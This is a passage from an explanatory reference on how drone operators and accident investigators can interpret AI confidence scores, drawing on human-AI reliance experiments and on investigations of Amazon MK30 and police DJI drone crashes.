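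Participants had significantly fewer failures with the simulated grades than with no report. They also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, which may account for some of the drop in failures. They let the robot drive more when its grade was fair or better, but they tended to follow the grade whether or not it was accurate. A random grade of "very good" could therefore lead someone to leave the robot in control when it was about to drive into a crater.

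#### Fast and slow advice for a drone operator

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a drone mission. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light and decided whether each object was a target. A marker over the object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. In some blocks of trials the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

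| Correct decisions by participants | Instant advice, 78% reliable | Delayed advice, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Overall, calculated from the rows above | 79% | 87% |

Participants with delayed advice did better in every row, but they would have done even better if they had always followed it. In 100 decisions with the 90% reliable advice, they corrected about six of its ten errors and changed about nine of its right answers to wrong ones. With the instant advice, they corrected about 11 errors and introduced about ten, so they were about as accurate as the AI.

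Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice led people to comply without thinking, while the delay gave them time to form their own view. The experiment can't show this, because speed and reliability changed together. People may have rejected more of the wrong answers because they had time to look, or because they had learned how each version behaved. A test of the delay alone would need equally reliable advice at both speeds.

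Participants had 2.5 seconds to answer, and the marker turned white for the last half-second, so instant advice was visible in colour for 2 seconds and delayed advice for only about 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. Participants who answered quickly in the delayed blocks might not have seen the advice at all.

The researchers also combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. When the advice was wrong, teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the instant version and 100% with the delayed one. The members never worked together, so these figures exclude any effect of discussion. The simulation still shows why a second operator may be a poor safeguard if both have seen the same wrong colour.

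### When the displayed score is wrong

The colours in that experiment gave the AI's answer without a score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when there is a score but it is badly calibrated. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed. They then saw the AI's answer with a percentage and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only the average score differed:

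| Average score shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores that were 10 points too high or too low removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. People accepted too much wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected too much good advice when they were too low. Only 26% of those shown scores that were too high and 29% of those shown scores that were too low recognised the error.

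A drone's scores can be much further off. In the earlier moorland example, a box with a score of 0.8 had only a 17% chance of containing a person.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on its answers before the main task. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, and those with the overconfident AI adopted less of its wrong advice. But they also lost trust in its answers, which were right 70% of the time, and rejected more of the correct ones. The warnings did not significantly improve their results. A screen that shows the corrected score is probably more useful to an operator than a warning that scores run 10 points too high.

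Correct scores may not help everyone equally. In a breast-cancer diagnosis experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low AI confidence made clinicians agree with the system less and take longer. High confidence slightly reduced their performance, probably because they checked less. A drone operator has a similar reason to be careful with a high score, especially when wrongly accepting the AI's output would have serious consequences.

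### Numbers, words and colours

Cancro and colleagues divide displays of this kind into text, numbers and graphics. The experiments described here show how people use each format, but they can't establish which works best because none presented the same uncertainty in different formats to comparable groups.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how people respond to different descriptions of an adviser in a military identification task. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and could change their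 answer.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and 4.6% with the other. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers varied the adviser's description and the correctness of its advice independently, so the description did not indicate whether a particular answer was right. A detector's "high confidence" label could mislead an operator in the same way if it described the model's test results rather than the specific detection on the screen.

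*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept AI advice but did not make their decisions more accurate. Wording such as "possibly a person" may therefore lead an operator to ignore more detection boxes, including ones that contain people.

Colours are quick to read, but the red and blue markers in the drone experiment didn't show how sure the AI was. More colours would add detail, but the operator would still need to know which confidence values each one covered. If the operator should investigate any box with a confidence above 0.6, an orange band from 0.4 to 0.8 would give the same colour to boxes that need investigating and boxes that may not.

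Numbers keep that detail but can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A count from similar cases, such as "8 of the last 10 boxes like this were people", shows both the rate and how little data it rests on. Cancro and colleagues list such counts among the forms researchers have used. For a drone, the count would be useful only if the earlier cases came from similar terrain and weather. A reasonable design might use colour to attract attention and show the count beside the box, though someone would need to test that combination with operators.

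### Trusting the system and relying on it correctly

Many studies ask participants how much they trust a system, because a questionnaire is easier to run than a test with known answers. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to monitor a simulated drone on a disaster mission for about five minutes, once with the standard screens and once with an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the assistant at 4.64 out of 5 on average. Their rating of mental demand was 2.29 without the assistant and 1.43 with it.

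The trust score combined two questions, on whether the assistant's support felt reliable and whether its behaviour was predictable. The study did not measure whether participants accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. High trust was appropriate if all the suggestions were right, but the score could have been just as high if some were wrong and everyone followed them. Saha and colleagues advise caution because the group was small.

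Correct reliance has to be measured against the truth. If an assistant is right in 90 of 100 cases and the operator accepts every answer, agreement is 100% and accuracy is 90%, but the operator has caught none of the ten errors. Another operator who rejects eight of those errors, along with eight correct answers, is also 90% accurate. A trust rating doesn't distinguish between the two operators, and which one is the better supervisor depends on what the errors would have caused.

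Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured both trust and reliance. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot about the same evidence. Participants gave an answer before and after using their tools.

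| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Trust in the interface (average rating) | – | 4.20 | 4.23 |

People trusted the dashboard and the chatbot almost equally, but those using the chatbot were much less likely to keep a correct answer when the software contradicted it. They were right 71% of the time, almost exactly as often as the software alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent explanations may have made wrong verdicts easier to accept.

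The researchers deliberately chose alerts for which the software's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, so the results show how people respond to explanations when the score is useless, but not how they would use a good score. The results are still a warning for investigators who might question a chatbot about a drone's log, because the participants were also reviewing past incidents.

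Trust ratings were also a poor guide to behaviour in two of the earlier experiments. In the city-photo experiment without feedback, trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the share of advice they adopted ranged from 40% to 70%. With the ground robot, the simulated grades reduced failures but barely changed reported trust. A high trust rating quoted by a manufacturer therefore does not show that operators will use its display well.

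### Why the experiments disagree

People followed displayed confidence closely in some experiments and largely ignored it in others. Their circumstances differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Time to decide | Feedback on correctness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone targets, instant advice | 2.5 s | Not described | Half of decisions wrong when the advice was wrong |
| Aircraft identification | 7 or 10 s | In practice rounds | Few changed their answers |
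| City photographs, first experiment | No limit described | None | Followed the scores, right or wrong |
| City photographs, second experiment | No limit described | Before the main task | Noticed bad scores but lost trust in good answers |
| Ground robot | No limit described | Visible result of each task | Followed the grades, even random ones |

Time pressure alone can't explain the pattern, since people changed few answers in the fairly quick aircraft task and many in the slower photo task. Whether they could check the answer may matter more. The easier aircraft images showed enough of the wings and tail for participants to compare them with a guide, but someone who doesn't recognise the city in a photo has little evidence to weigh against an AI that is 80% sure. A drone operator with a clear picture is closer to the participants who could use the guide, while one looking at an infrared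 smudge four pixels wide is closer to the person who doesn't recognise the city.

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they adopt an AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting that answer when it conflicted with the participant's own. This helped only if the confidence was justified. After seeing the AI's answers, participants were right about 50% of the time, although they knew the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. Explanations then did not make them more accurate, although their confidence had increased.

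Feedback lets people judge an AI by their own experience instead of its stated confidence. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted the AI's advice more than its stated confidence did. But the second city-photo experiment shows that people can overcorrect. In drone searches, the feedback is also one-sided, because an operator who ignores a low-scoring box usually doesn't find out whether it held a person.

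**Training** is a plausible reason for the difference between cadets and the public, but the study did not isolate its effect. Among easier cases with wrong AI advice, the adjusted rate of switching to the wrong answer was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in practice and knew more about AI, and the rates are adjusted for both. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and other differences may remain. The drone cyberattack study required participants to have general knowledge of AI, and many still gave up correct answers. Practice with a particular drone's mistakes might help more, but these experiments didn't test that.

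Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the number of cases is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% may include people who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it.

The effect of **workload** on how operators use confidence remains largely untested. The drone-target task kept visibility poor throughout, so it had no easy condition for comparison. SPIRIT and the disaster assistant both reduced people's reported workload, but neither study measured whether less busy operators are better at spotting wrong advice. This gap is important for a company whose staff may supervise several drones, because an operator who handles ten alerts an hour carefully might start accepting them automatically at 60.

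### What to ask before acting on a score

An operator may have only seconds once an alert appears, so most of these questions need an answer before take-off:

- What does the score refer to: the object, its position or the mission?
- How often were similar scores right in similar conditions? The supplier or fleet manager should have a count, such as 160 people in 200 checked boxes scored around 0.8. Without one, the score is useful only for ranking the boxes.
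- Has the system checked whether today's conditions are familiar? If its training pictures contained no snow, a high score in snow deserves little weight.
- What will the drone do if nobody responds? An operator needs to know whether silence means that it waits, keeps searching or starts tracking.
- What can I see for myself? Where time allows, the operator should look at the picture before the score, and note any disagreement instead of adjusting the first impression to fit the number.
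- Would a different score change my decision? If a missed person is bad enough to justify checking at 2%, there is no reason to hesitate over whether the true figure is 40% or 60%.

The operator has reason to take another look at the 0.43 detection in the snow. The score is unreliable because the model was trained on too few images of snow, but the detection may be a real victim, and taking a second set of images causes only a short delay.

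## Reading recorded confidence after an accident

After a crash, an investigator has to work out what the drone's software was treating as true in the last seconds of the flight. A recorded confidence score could help, but the published accounts of accidents involving Amazon's MK30 don't contain one. They give altitudes, times, weather and probable causes, and much of that comes from Amazon.

### Four accidents involving the MK30

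#### December 2024: two false landings

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and come back to land when its software cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). The second drone's software did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, false readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures height, made the software treat both drones as if they were on the ground. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds, so an operator could hardly have intervened.

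Press accounts disagree about whether it was raining. Claims Journal describes a light rain and says the NTSB found that a software update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause statement in RecallCheck's copy of the NTSB record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention rain.

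Both accounts could be right, because the weather in an NTSB report may come from a station some distance away. In the report on the MK30's February 2025 accident, the observation came from a station one nautical mile from the site and was made 20 minutes after the crash. The accounts agree on the false altitude and the update, so those findings are firmer than any about the role of rain.

The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs that the ground pushed in on landing. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software registered a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. If so, two working prongs would have overridden the false lidar reading. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It also said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors,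 and that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

None of these accounts includes a confidence value for the landing. The software may never have calculated one, because a rule that cuts the power when the measured height falls below a limit can work without it.

#### February 2025: a cart under the drone

Two months later, Amazon tested the MK30's "safe contingent landing", in which the drone looks for a clear place to land when something goes wrong. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and fell to the ground.

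The movements suggest that the software registered the drone above and responded to it. They don't show whether it detected the cart. It may have missed the cart, misjudged the distance, or detected the cart but prioritized avoiding the other drone. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which is consistent with all three possibilities. The agency did not explain the second climb or publish a confidence value.

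The NTSB based its narrative on what Amazon reported and did not travel to the site. The findings also include "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the narrative describes no control input by the MK30's pilot.

#### October 2025: two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. An unofficial archive reproduces the NTSB's accounts in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), which give this sequence:

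| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop about 200 feet above the ground, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

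The crane went up after the rooftop scan, so the flight plan could have relied on out-of-date information, but that doesn't explain why neither drone avoided the crane. According to FLYING, the MK30 is designed to start a contingent landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle. The published data show where the drones flew, but not whether their sensors registered the crane.

The second drone was flying east. If it kept to the MK30's usual 67 mph, it covered about 390 feet in the last four seconds, so it started descending before it reached the crane, perhaps to avoid it. If it hit the crane first and lost speed, it simply fell. Investigators could probably tell which happened from a log of the commands sent to the motors.

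The first drone's recorded height of about 200 feet also conflicts with the crane operator's estimate that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet. An inspection found paint from the drones on the crane. Measuring the height of those marks would give a figure that doesn't depend on the drone's altitude sensors or the operator's estimate.

Amazon paused deliveries, completed an internal review and planned to resume the next day (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). The company said "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them" and introduced visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes (DroneXL, 2025). Its statement could be true in the narrow sense that every part worked as designed. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents pilots, disagreed, arguing that two strikes on one obstacle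 within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

The archive's copy from August 2026 lists both cases as factual reports, without a probable cause. Neither contains a confidence value.

#### November 2026: a cable in Michigan

The Huntington Woods crash from the start of this reference has the least evidence so far. According to the FAA's preliminary report, which Mint quotes, the drone hit a fibre cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines during take-off. The customer, Jim Brennan, said he realised that the drone would come up beneath a wire. His wife filmed it struggling to fly. Amazon said in a statement that the drone "landed on a resident's garage".

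The drone climbed, so its software must have treated the climb as acceptable. Nobody has published a score for that decision or reported whether the drone detected the cable. The NTSB had not decided whether to open a formal investigation when Michigan Public published *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information*.

The NTSB may not investigate a drone accident at all. In November 2025, an MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery and made a contingent landing with damaged propellers. The NTSB classed this as a "non-action event" and declined to investigate, although a minor strike can involve the same perception error as a serious one. The FAA did open an inquiry.

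### A police drone whose warnings matched the wreckage

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had much better evidence when a police DJI Matrice 300 fell onto a street in West Bridgford, Nottinghamshire, on 1 June 2026. UKNIP (2026) summarises the AAIB's report of 12 November. Just over four minutes into the flight, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock the folding motor arms. The drone was about 380 feet up and 355 metres from its pilot, who started to bring it back. Nine seconds later the controller displayed a propulsion fault warning and an instruction to make a forced landing, and the drone then spun and fell.

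In the wreckage, three of the four locking collars were still secure and the rear right one had come off its thread. DJI concluded that the rear right arm folded in flight because someone had not fitted it correctly. The AAIB found that the police checklist did not require pilots to check the locks before every flight. The pilot had positioned the arms at the start of his shift but did not check the locks again before take-off.

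The first warning and the wreckage both point to the same part. The warning was about the sleeves, and the collar lay detached in the wreckage. A perception error usually leaves no comparable physical evidence, because a camera that failed to detect a cable may look and work exactly like one that detected it.

The AAIB has investigated similar failures that came without such warnings. In a 2021 crash at Blacon, Chester, the crew heard a "cutting noise" just after launch (AAIB, 2022). For another 2021 crash, in Gloucestershire, the AAIB wrote that the damage suggested an unlocked arm but was not conclusive. There is even less evidence for a Matrice 300 that fell "without warning" in Durham in August 2025, which has only a short AAIB entry.

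Short entries of this kind deserve less weight than full investigations. The AAIB (2026) cautions that they rely wholly or largely on information from the person in command of the aircraft, and that it can't guarantee their accuracy. DroneXL (2026) criticises the AAIB for giving only a short entry to a serious accident in August 2025, when a Kent Police drone hit an overhead cable and crashed into a child, who needed hospital treatment for hand injuries. The published finding was that the crew had not identified the cable during a rapid deployment.

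### From a log entry to a finding

Suppose a delivery drone climbs from a garden and hits a cable. Its log has the entry "clear to climb: 0.97" from two seconds before the impact. This hypothetical case shows the steps an investigator would need to take before drawing any conclusion from such a number.

The investigator starts by finding out what the number measures. It might be a detector's score, the share of the image that looked free of obstacles, the planner's preference for climbing, or the share of simulated climbs that succeeded. The investigator has to check the documentation or code for the exact software version on the drone. The December 2024 crashes followed a recent update, so the version from a month earlier might have behaved differently.

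Next, investigators need to align the clocks. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of ordinary clock time, and a phone or controller may also be several seconds off. In West Bridgford, an uncorrected difference of 18 seconds between two logs could have made the first warning appear to come after the loss of control. Investigators can align records by finding an event that appears in all of them, such as the jolt of the impact. They need a second event, such as take-off, to check whether one clock runs faster than another. If two clocks differ by 2.0 seconds at take-off and 2.3 seconds at an impact ten minutes later, the difference at the halfway point was probably about 2.15 seconds. Sound takes time to travel, so a phone 170 metres away records the impact half a second late.

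The software calculates each score after the camera takes the picture, and the score may reach the screen later still. If the calculation takes 0.3 seconds and the drone is climbing at 3 metres a second, the drone will be 0.9 metres above where it took the picture by the time the score is ready.

The investigator then looks for the threshold in force at that moment, which may differ from the default in the manual if an operator or an update changed it. Suppose the drone climbed at a score of 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 would explain the climb. If the threshold was 0.98, another rule may have overridden the check, the log may hold a different quantity from the one the planner used, or the software may have a defect. Some systems also require the score to stay above the threshold for several frames, so a single high value may not have triggered anything.

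To establish what the operator could see, investigators need the display software and its settings as well as the drone's log. A confidence score of 0.97 might have appeared as a number or a green symbol, or not at all. The wording of a warning also matters, as well as whether it appeared. In 2020, Dorset Police flew a DJI Matrice 210 in Poole in gusts of almost 40 mph, beyond the maker's suggested limits, and one of its two batteries switched off shortly after take-off, according to DroneXL (2022). The drone hit a house. DroneDJ (2022) reports that the AAIB recommended that DJI change its wind warning messages and explain in the manual what happens when one battery disconnects.

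After that, the investigator can compare the score with calibration data for similar conditions. The Huntington Woods drone crashed at about half past four on a November afternoon, so results from summer flights at midday would be a poor comparison. But narrowing the conditions leaves fewer flights to count. If the maker has 40 comparable climbs with the same score and all 40 were clear, the true error rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. The investigator could not tell from those records whether a score of 0.97 was reliable or should have been 0.93.

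### Replaying the sensor data

The final step is to run the recorded sensor data through the same software, then alter the data and see how the output changes. Investigators can use this to learn things they can't learn from the log alone, such as whether the drone would have climbed if the cable had been thicker.

Before engineers change anything in a replay, they have to check that it reproduces the flight by running the recorded data unchanged and comparing the result with the logged score. A difference may come from compressed video, missing frames, a different processor or unrecorded sensor data. Small rounding differences can also matter near a threshold. If 20 identical runs give scores from 0.94 to 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, investigators can't tell from the replay whether the flight's score was above or below the threshold. They should report the whole range instead of the run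 that best matches the accident.

Once the replay matches, engineers can change one thing at a time. For the December 2024 crashes, they could run the recorded lidar data through the software from before and after the update. If only the newer version reports a landing, the update is a cause. They could then remove the readings that look like reflections from raindrops. If the false landing disappears, rain or something that reflects light similarly probably contributed, whatever the nearest weather station recorded. For the crane strikes, they could erase the crane from the images. If none of the software's outputs change, the crane had no effect on them.

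These tests stop working once the drone would have flown differently. Suppose a stricter threshold makes the software stop the climb at 4 metres. The recorded video continues up to the cable, so above 4 metres it no longer shows what the drone's camera would have seen. Engineers need a simulator for the rest of the flight, and the result depends on how realistically it draws a thin cable against the sky.

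Changing an image can also create something unlike anything in the detector's training data. Digitally thickening a cable, for example, may leave an unnatural edge that the detector may respond to. Engineers can run a better test by making the change in several ways and, as a control, altering an empty part of the sky in the same ways. Flying an identical drone towards a soft cable in the same light would avoid the problem, at some expense.

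### Why one crash can't test a score of 0.97

A calibrated confidence of 0.97 is wrong about 3 times in 100, so a drone that reports 0.97 and then hits a cable does not by itself show overconfidence. Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If each flight involved one "clear to climb" decision at a calibrated 0.97, about 180 of those decisions (6,000 × 0.03) would be wrong every day.

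Most of these errors may not cause a crash, since a drone can miss an undetected cable by a metre. If one wrong clearance in 1,000 led to a collision, there would be about one collision every five and a half days. The log from each would show a confidence of 0.97, and the scores would still be perfectly calibrated.

A crash provides so little information about calibration because of how investigators choose their cases. They open the file because the drone hit something. Once they know that it hit a cable in its path, the clearance was certainly wrong, whether decisions at 0.97 are usually right 97% of the time or 95%. The next table compares this with a random sample, in which the number of errors does depend on the true rate:

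| Flights examined | Wrong clearances if 97% are right | Wrong clearances if 95% are right |
|---|---|---|
| One, chosen because the drone hit a cable | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 30, give or take 5 | 50, give or take 7 |
| All 6,000 in a day | 180, give or take 13 | 300, give or take 17 |

The ranges are one standard deviation and assume independent flights. A thousand randomly chosen flights would usually be enough to tell 97% from 95%. No number of crash files would be enough without data from the other flights.

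It is hard to find out which clearances were wrong, because a flight without a collision does not prove that the air was clear. Someone would have to review the images, and they may miss the same thin cable that the detector missed. Visits to a sample of the gardens or records from cable companies would be a better check. The fleet manager also has to keep the scores from uneventful flights, because nobody can calculate the error rate from accident logs alone.

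An extreme score is different, because it implies that errors will almost never happen. If a score of 0.999999 is accurate, a fleet making 6,000 clearances a day at that score should make one wrong clearance about every 167 days. The chance of seeing one in the first week would be about 4%, so a crash that week would be a good reason to doubt the score. This inference depends on the number of flights without a crash as well as on the crash itself.

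#### Checking the conditions of the accident

A fleet average can hide the problem that caused a crash. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 gardens have an overhead cable, and 100 of the day's 180 wrong clearances occur there. The score of 0.97 is still right on average:

| Gardens | Clearances | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overhead cable | 300 | 100 | 67% |
| Without one | 5,700 | 80 | 98.6% |
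| All | 6,000 | 180 | 97% |

The 0.97 is badly misleading for a drone under a cable. An investigator who checked only the average would miss a software fault that matters specifically in these gardens.

Investigators can make any software look bad if they calculate its error rate from a group of cases defined too closely around the accident. "Gardens with a black cable, a wooden fence and low sun from the left" may describe only the garden where the drone crashed, and the error rate there is 100%. Investigators should define the group by something known to affect the detector, such as the width of the cable in pixels. They should do this before counting the errors and leave the accident itself out of the count.

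### When the recorded score was low

A low score in the log can look like an ignored warning even when the operator never saw it. Suppose the log of the invented cable strike also contains "possible cable: 0.35", recorded four seconds before the impact. If the display hid everything below 0.5, the operator never saw that entry. Investigators would then need to ask why the designers chose 0.5, and whether the drone itself should have stopped at a lower score.

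Even if the screen showed the score, the operator needed time to act on it. The West Bridgford pilot saw the first warning and turned the drone back. The drone would have had to fly at 39 metres a second, or about 88 mph, to cover 355 metres in the nine seconds before the next warnings. An immediate forced landing might have been quicker, but the drone was over a residential area and the pilot could not tell from the first message how soon the arm would fail.

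Knowing the outcome makes warnings in a drone's log look clearer than they were. This effect, called hindsight bias, is particularly strong when an investigator reads the log backwards from the crash, because the one relevant entry stands out from hundreds of others. It helps to read the log forwards and write a timeline with separate columns for what the drone recorded, what the screen showed and what the operator could still do, completing each row before moving to the next.

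A blind review is a stronger safeguard. Colleagues who don't know about the accident could watch 20 recordings with similar scores, 19 from uneventful flights and one from the accident, all cut off before the outcome, and decide each time whether to stop the drone. If they stop only the accident flight, its screen did contain a recognisable warning. If they stop 12 of the 20, including the accident flight, the same caution would also have stopped 11 of the 19 uneventful flights. An investigator who blames the operator for not stopping would then have to accept those 11 stops as well.

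The NTSB states in its reports that it does not assign fault. US law bars the use of those reports as evidence in civil claims for damages, though parties may be able to use a separate factual report.

### When there is no score

A missing score is easy to mistake for proof that the drone was unaware of the danger. The log can lack a value for several unrelated reasons, and each leaves different traces:

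| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The detector missed the object | The same frames contain scores for other objects, and a replay also finds nothing |
| The software dropped a low score | A replay with the threshold set to zero produces a score for the object |
| A fixed rule made the decision | The code compares a reading with a limit and contains no estimate of confidence |
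| The software did not log the field | Logs from ordinary flights with the same version lack it too |
| Recording stopped early | Other values end at the same moment |

The quickest check is to open the log of an uneventful flight by the same model with the same software. If that log also has no detection scores, their absence from the accident log is no evidence about the cable.

The first Arizona drone is an example of the last row. Its data end 150 feet west of the crane, about a second and a half of flight at 67 mph. The crane's boom leaned outwards and may have been closer, but some of the final moments could still be missing from the data, in which case a detection in the last second would have left no record.

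Investigators should also be careful with values that look like scores but may not be. A zero may mean very low confidence, or it may be a default the software writes before the detector has started. If the zero appears throughout the preflight check and does not change during the flight, it is probably the default.

### Explanations produced after the flight

Some tools can explain a decision after the event. For example, a heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a detector, and a language model can read the log and write an account of why the drone climbed. These explanations can suggest where to look, but they are not records of what happened during the flight.

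A language model that writes "the drone climbed because the lawn was clear" is giving a plausible reason, perhaps without access to the software's calculations. The investigator can test that reason in a replay by adding a person to the lawn. If the drone still climbs, the explanation is wrong. Heat maps need testing too. If one marks the sky above the garden as influencing the decision, covering that part of the image should change the score.

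The investigator should also record when each explanation was produced and store the explanations separately from the flight data. Otherwise a later reader could mistake a sentence generated in December for a message the drone logged in November. In the cyberattack experiment described earlier, people who questioned a chatbot often gave up correct first answers when the software was wrong. An investigator can reduce that risk by writing down a provisional explanation before asking the chatbot for one.

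### Relying on the maker's data and tools

Usually only the maker can decode the log, say exactly what a field meant and rerun the software, but the maker also has an interest in the result. In the published cases, DJI concluded that someone had not fitted the police drone's arm correctly, Amazon supplied the account of the February 2025 test, and Amazon conducted its own review before resuming flights in Arizona.

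Investigators involve manufacturers because they need the manufacturers' knowledge. In its investigation of a driverless car that hit a pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, the NTSB lists the car's developer, Waymo, as a party alongside the local police. DJI has said that investigations are necessary to understand what causes accidents and that it routinely takes part in them.

A manufacturer's conclusion is easier to accept when other evidence supports it. DJI's finding about the motor arm is consistent with the detached collar and with an earlier case the AAIB investigated. AAIB's *DJI Matrice 300* (2022) describes three arms that had broken away from the body with their collars still in place, and a fourth that had broken at its hinge and had a loose collar. No comparable published evidence supports Amazon's statement that its technology had no issue in Arizona, because nobody outside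 the company has published what the drones' sensors detected.

Investigators can check the maker's work without having to write their own software:

- They copy the drone's storage and calculate its hash before the maker receives it, so that any later change is detectable.
- They ask for the original data as well as the maker's converted version.
- They include a test file with known values among the logs they send, to check that the maker's tool reads them correctly.
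- They choose the replay variations themselves and watch the runs, or ask an independent laboratory to repeat them.
- They draw the random sample of uneventful flights themselves instead of accepting a selection.

The last of these would matter a great deal in the Michigan case if the NTSB opens an investigation. Amazon says it investigates whenever a delivery does not go as planned and uses the findings to improve the service. A useful set of records would include the images and detections from the garden, the threshold for climbing and the software versions, along with the same data from perhaps a thousand other climbs. Some of those drones will have climbed past cables without touching them, and investigators could use their logs to check whether the software had detected the cables or the drones had missed them by chance.
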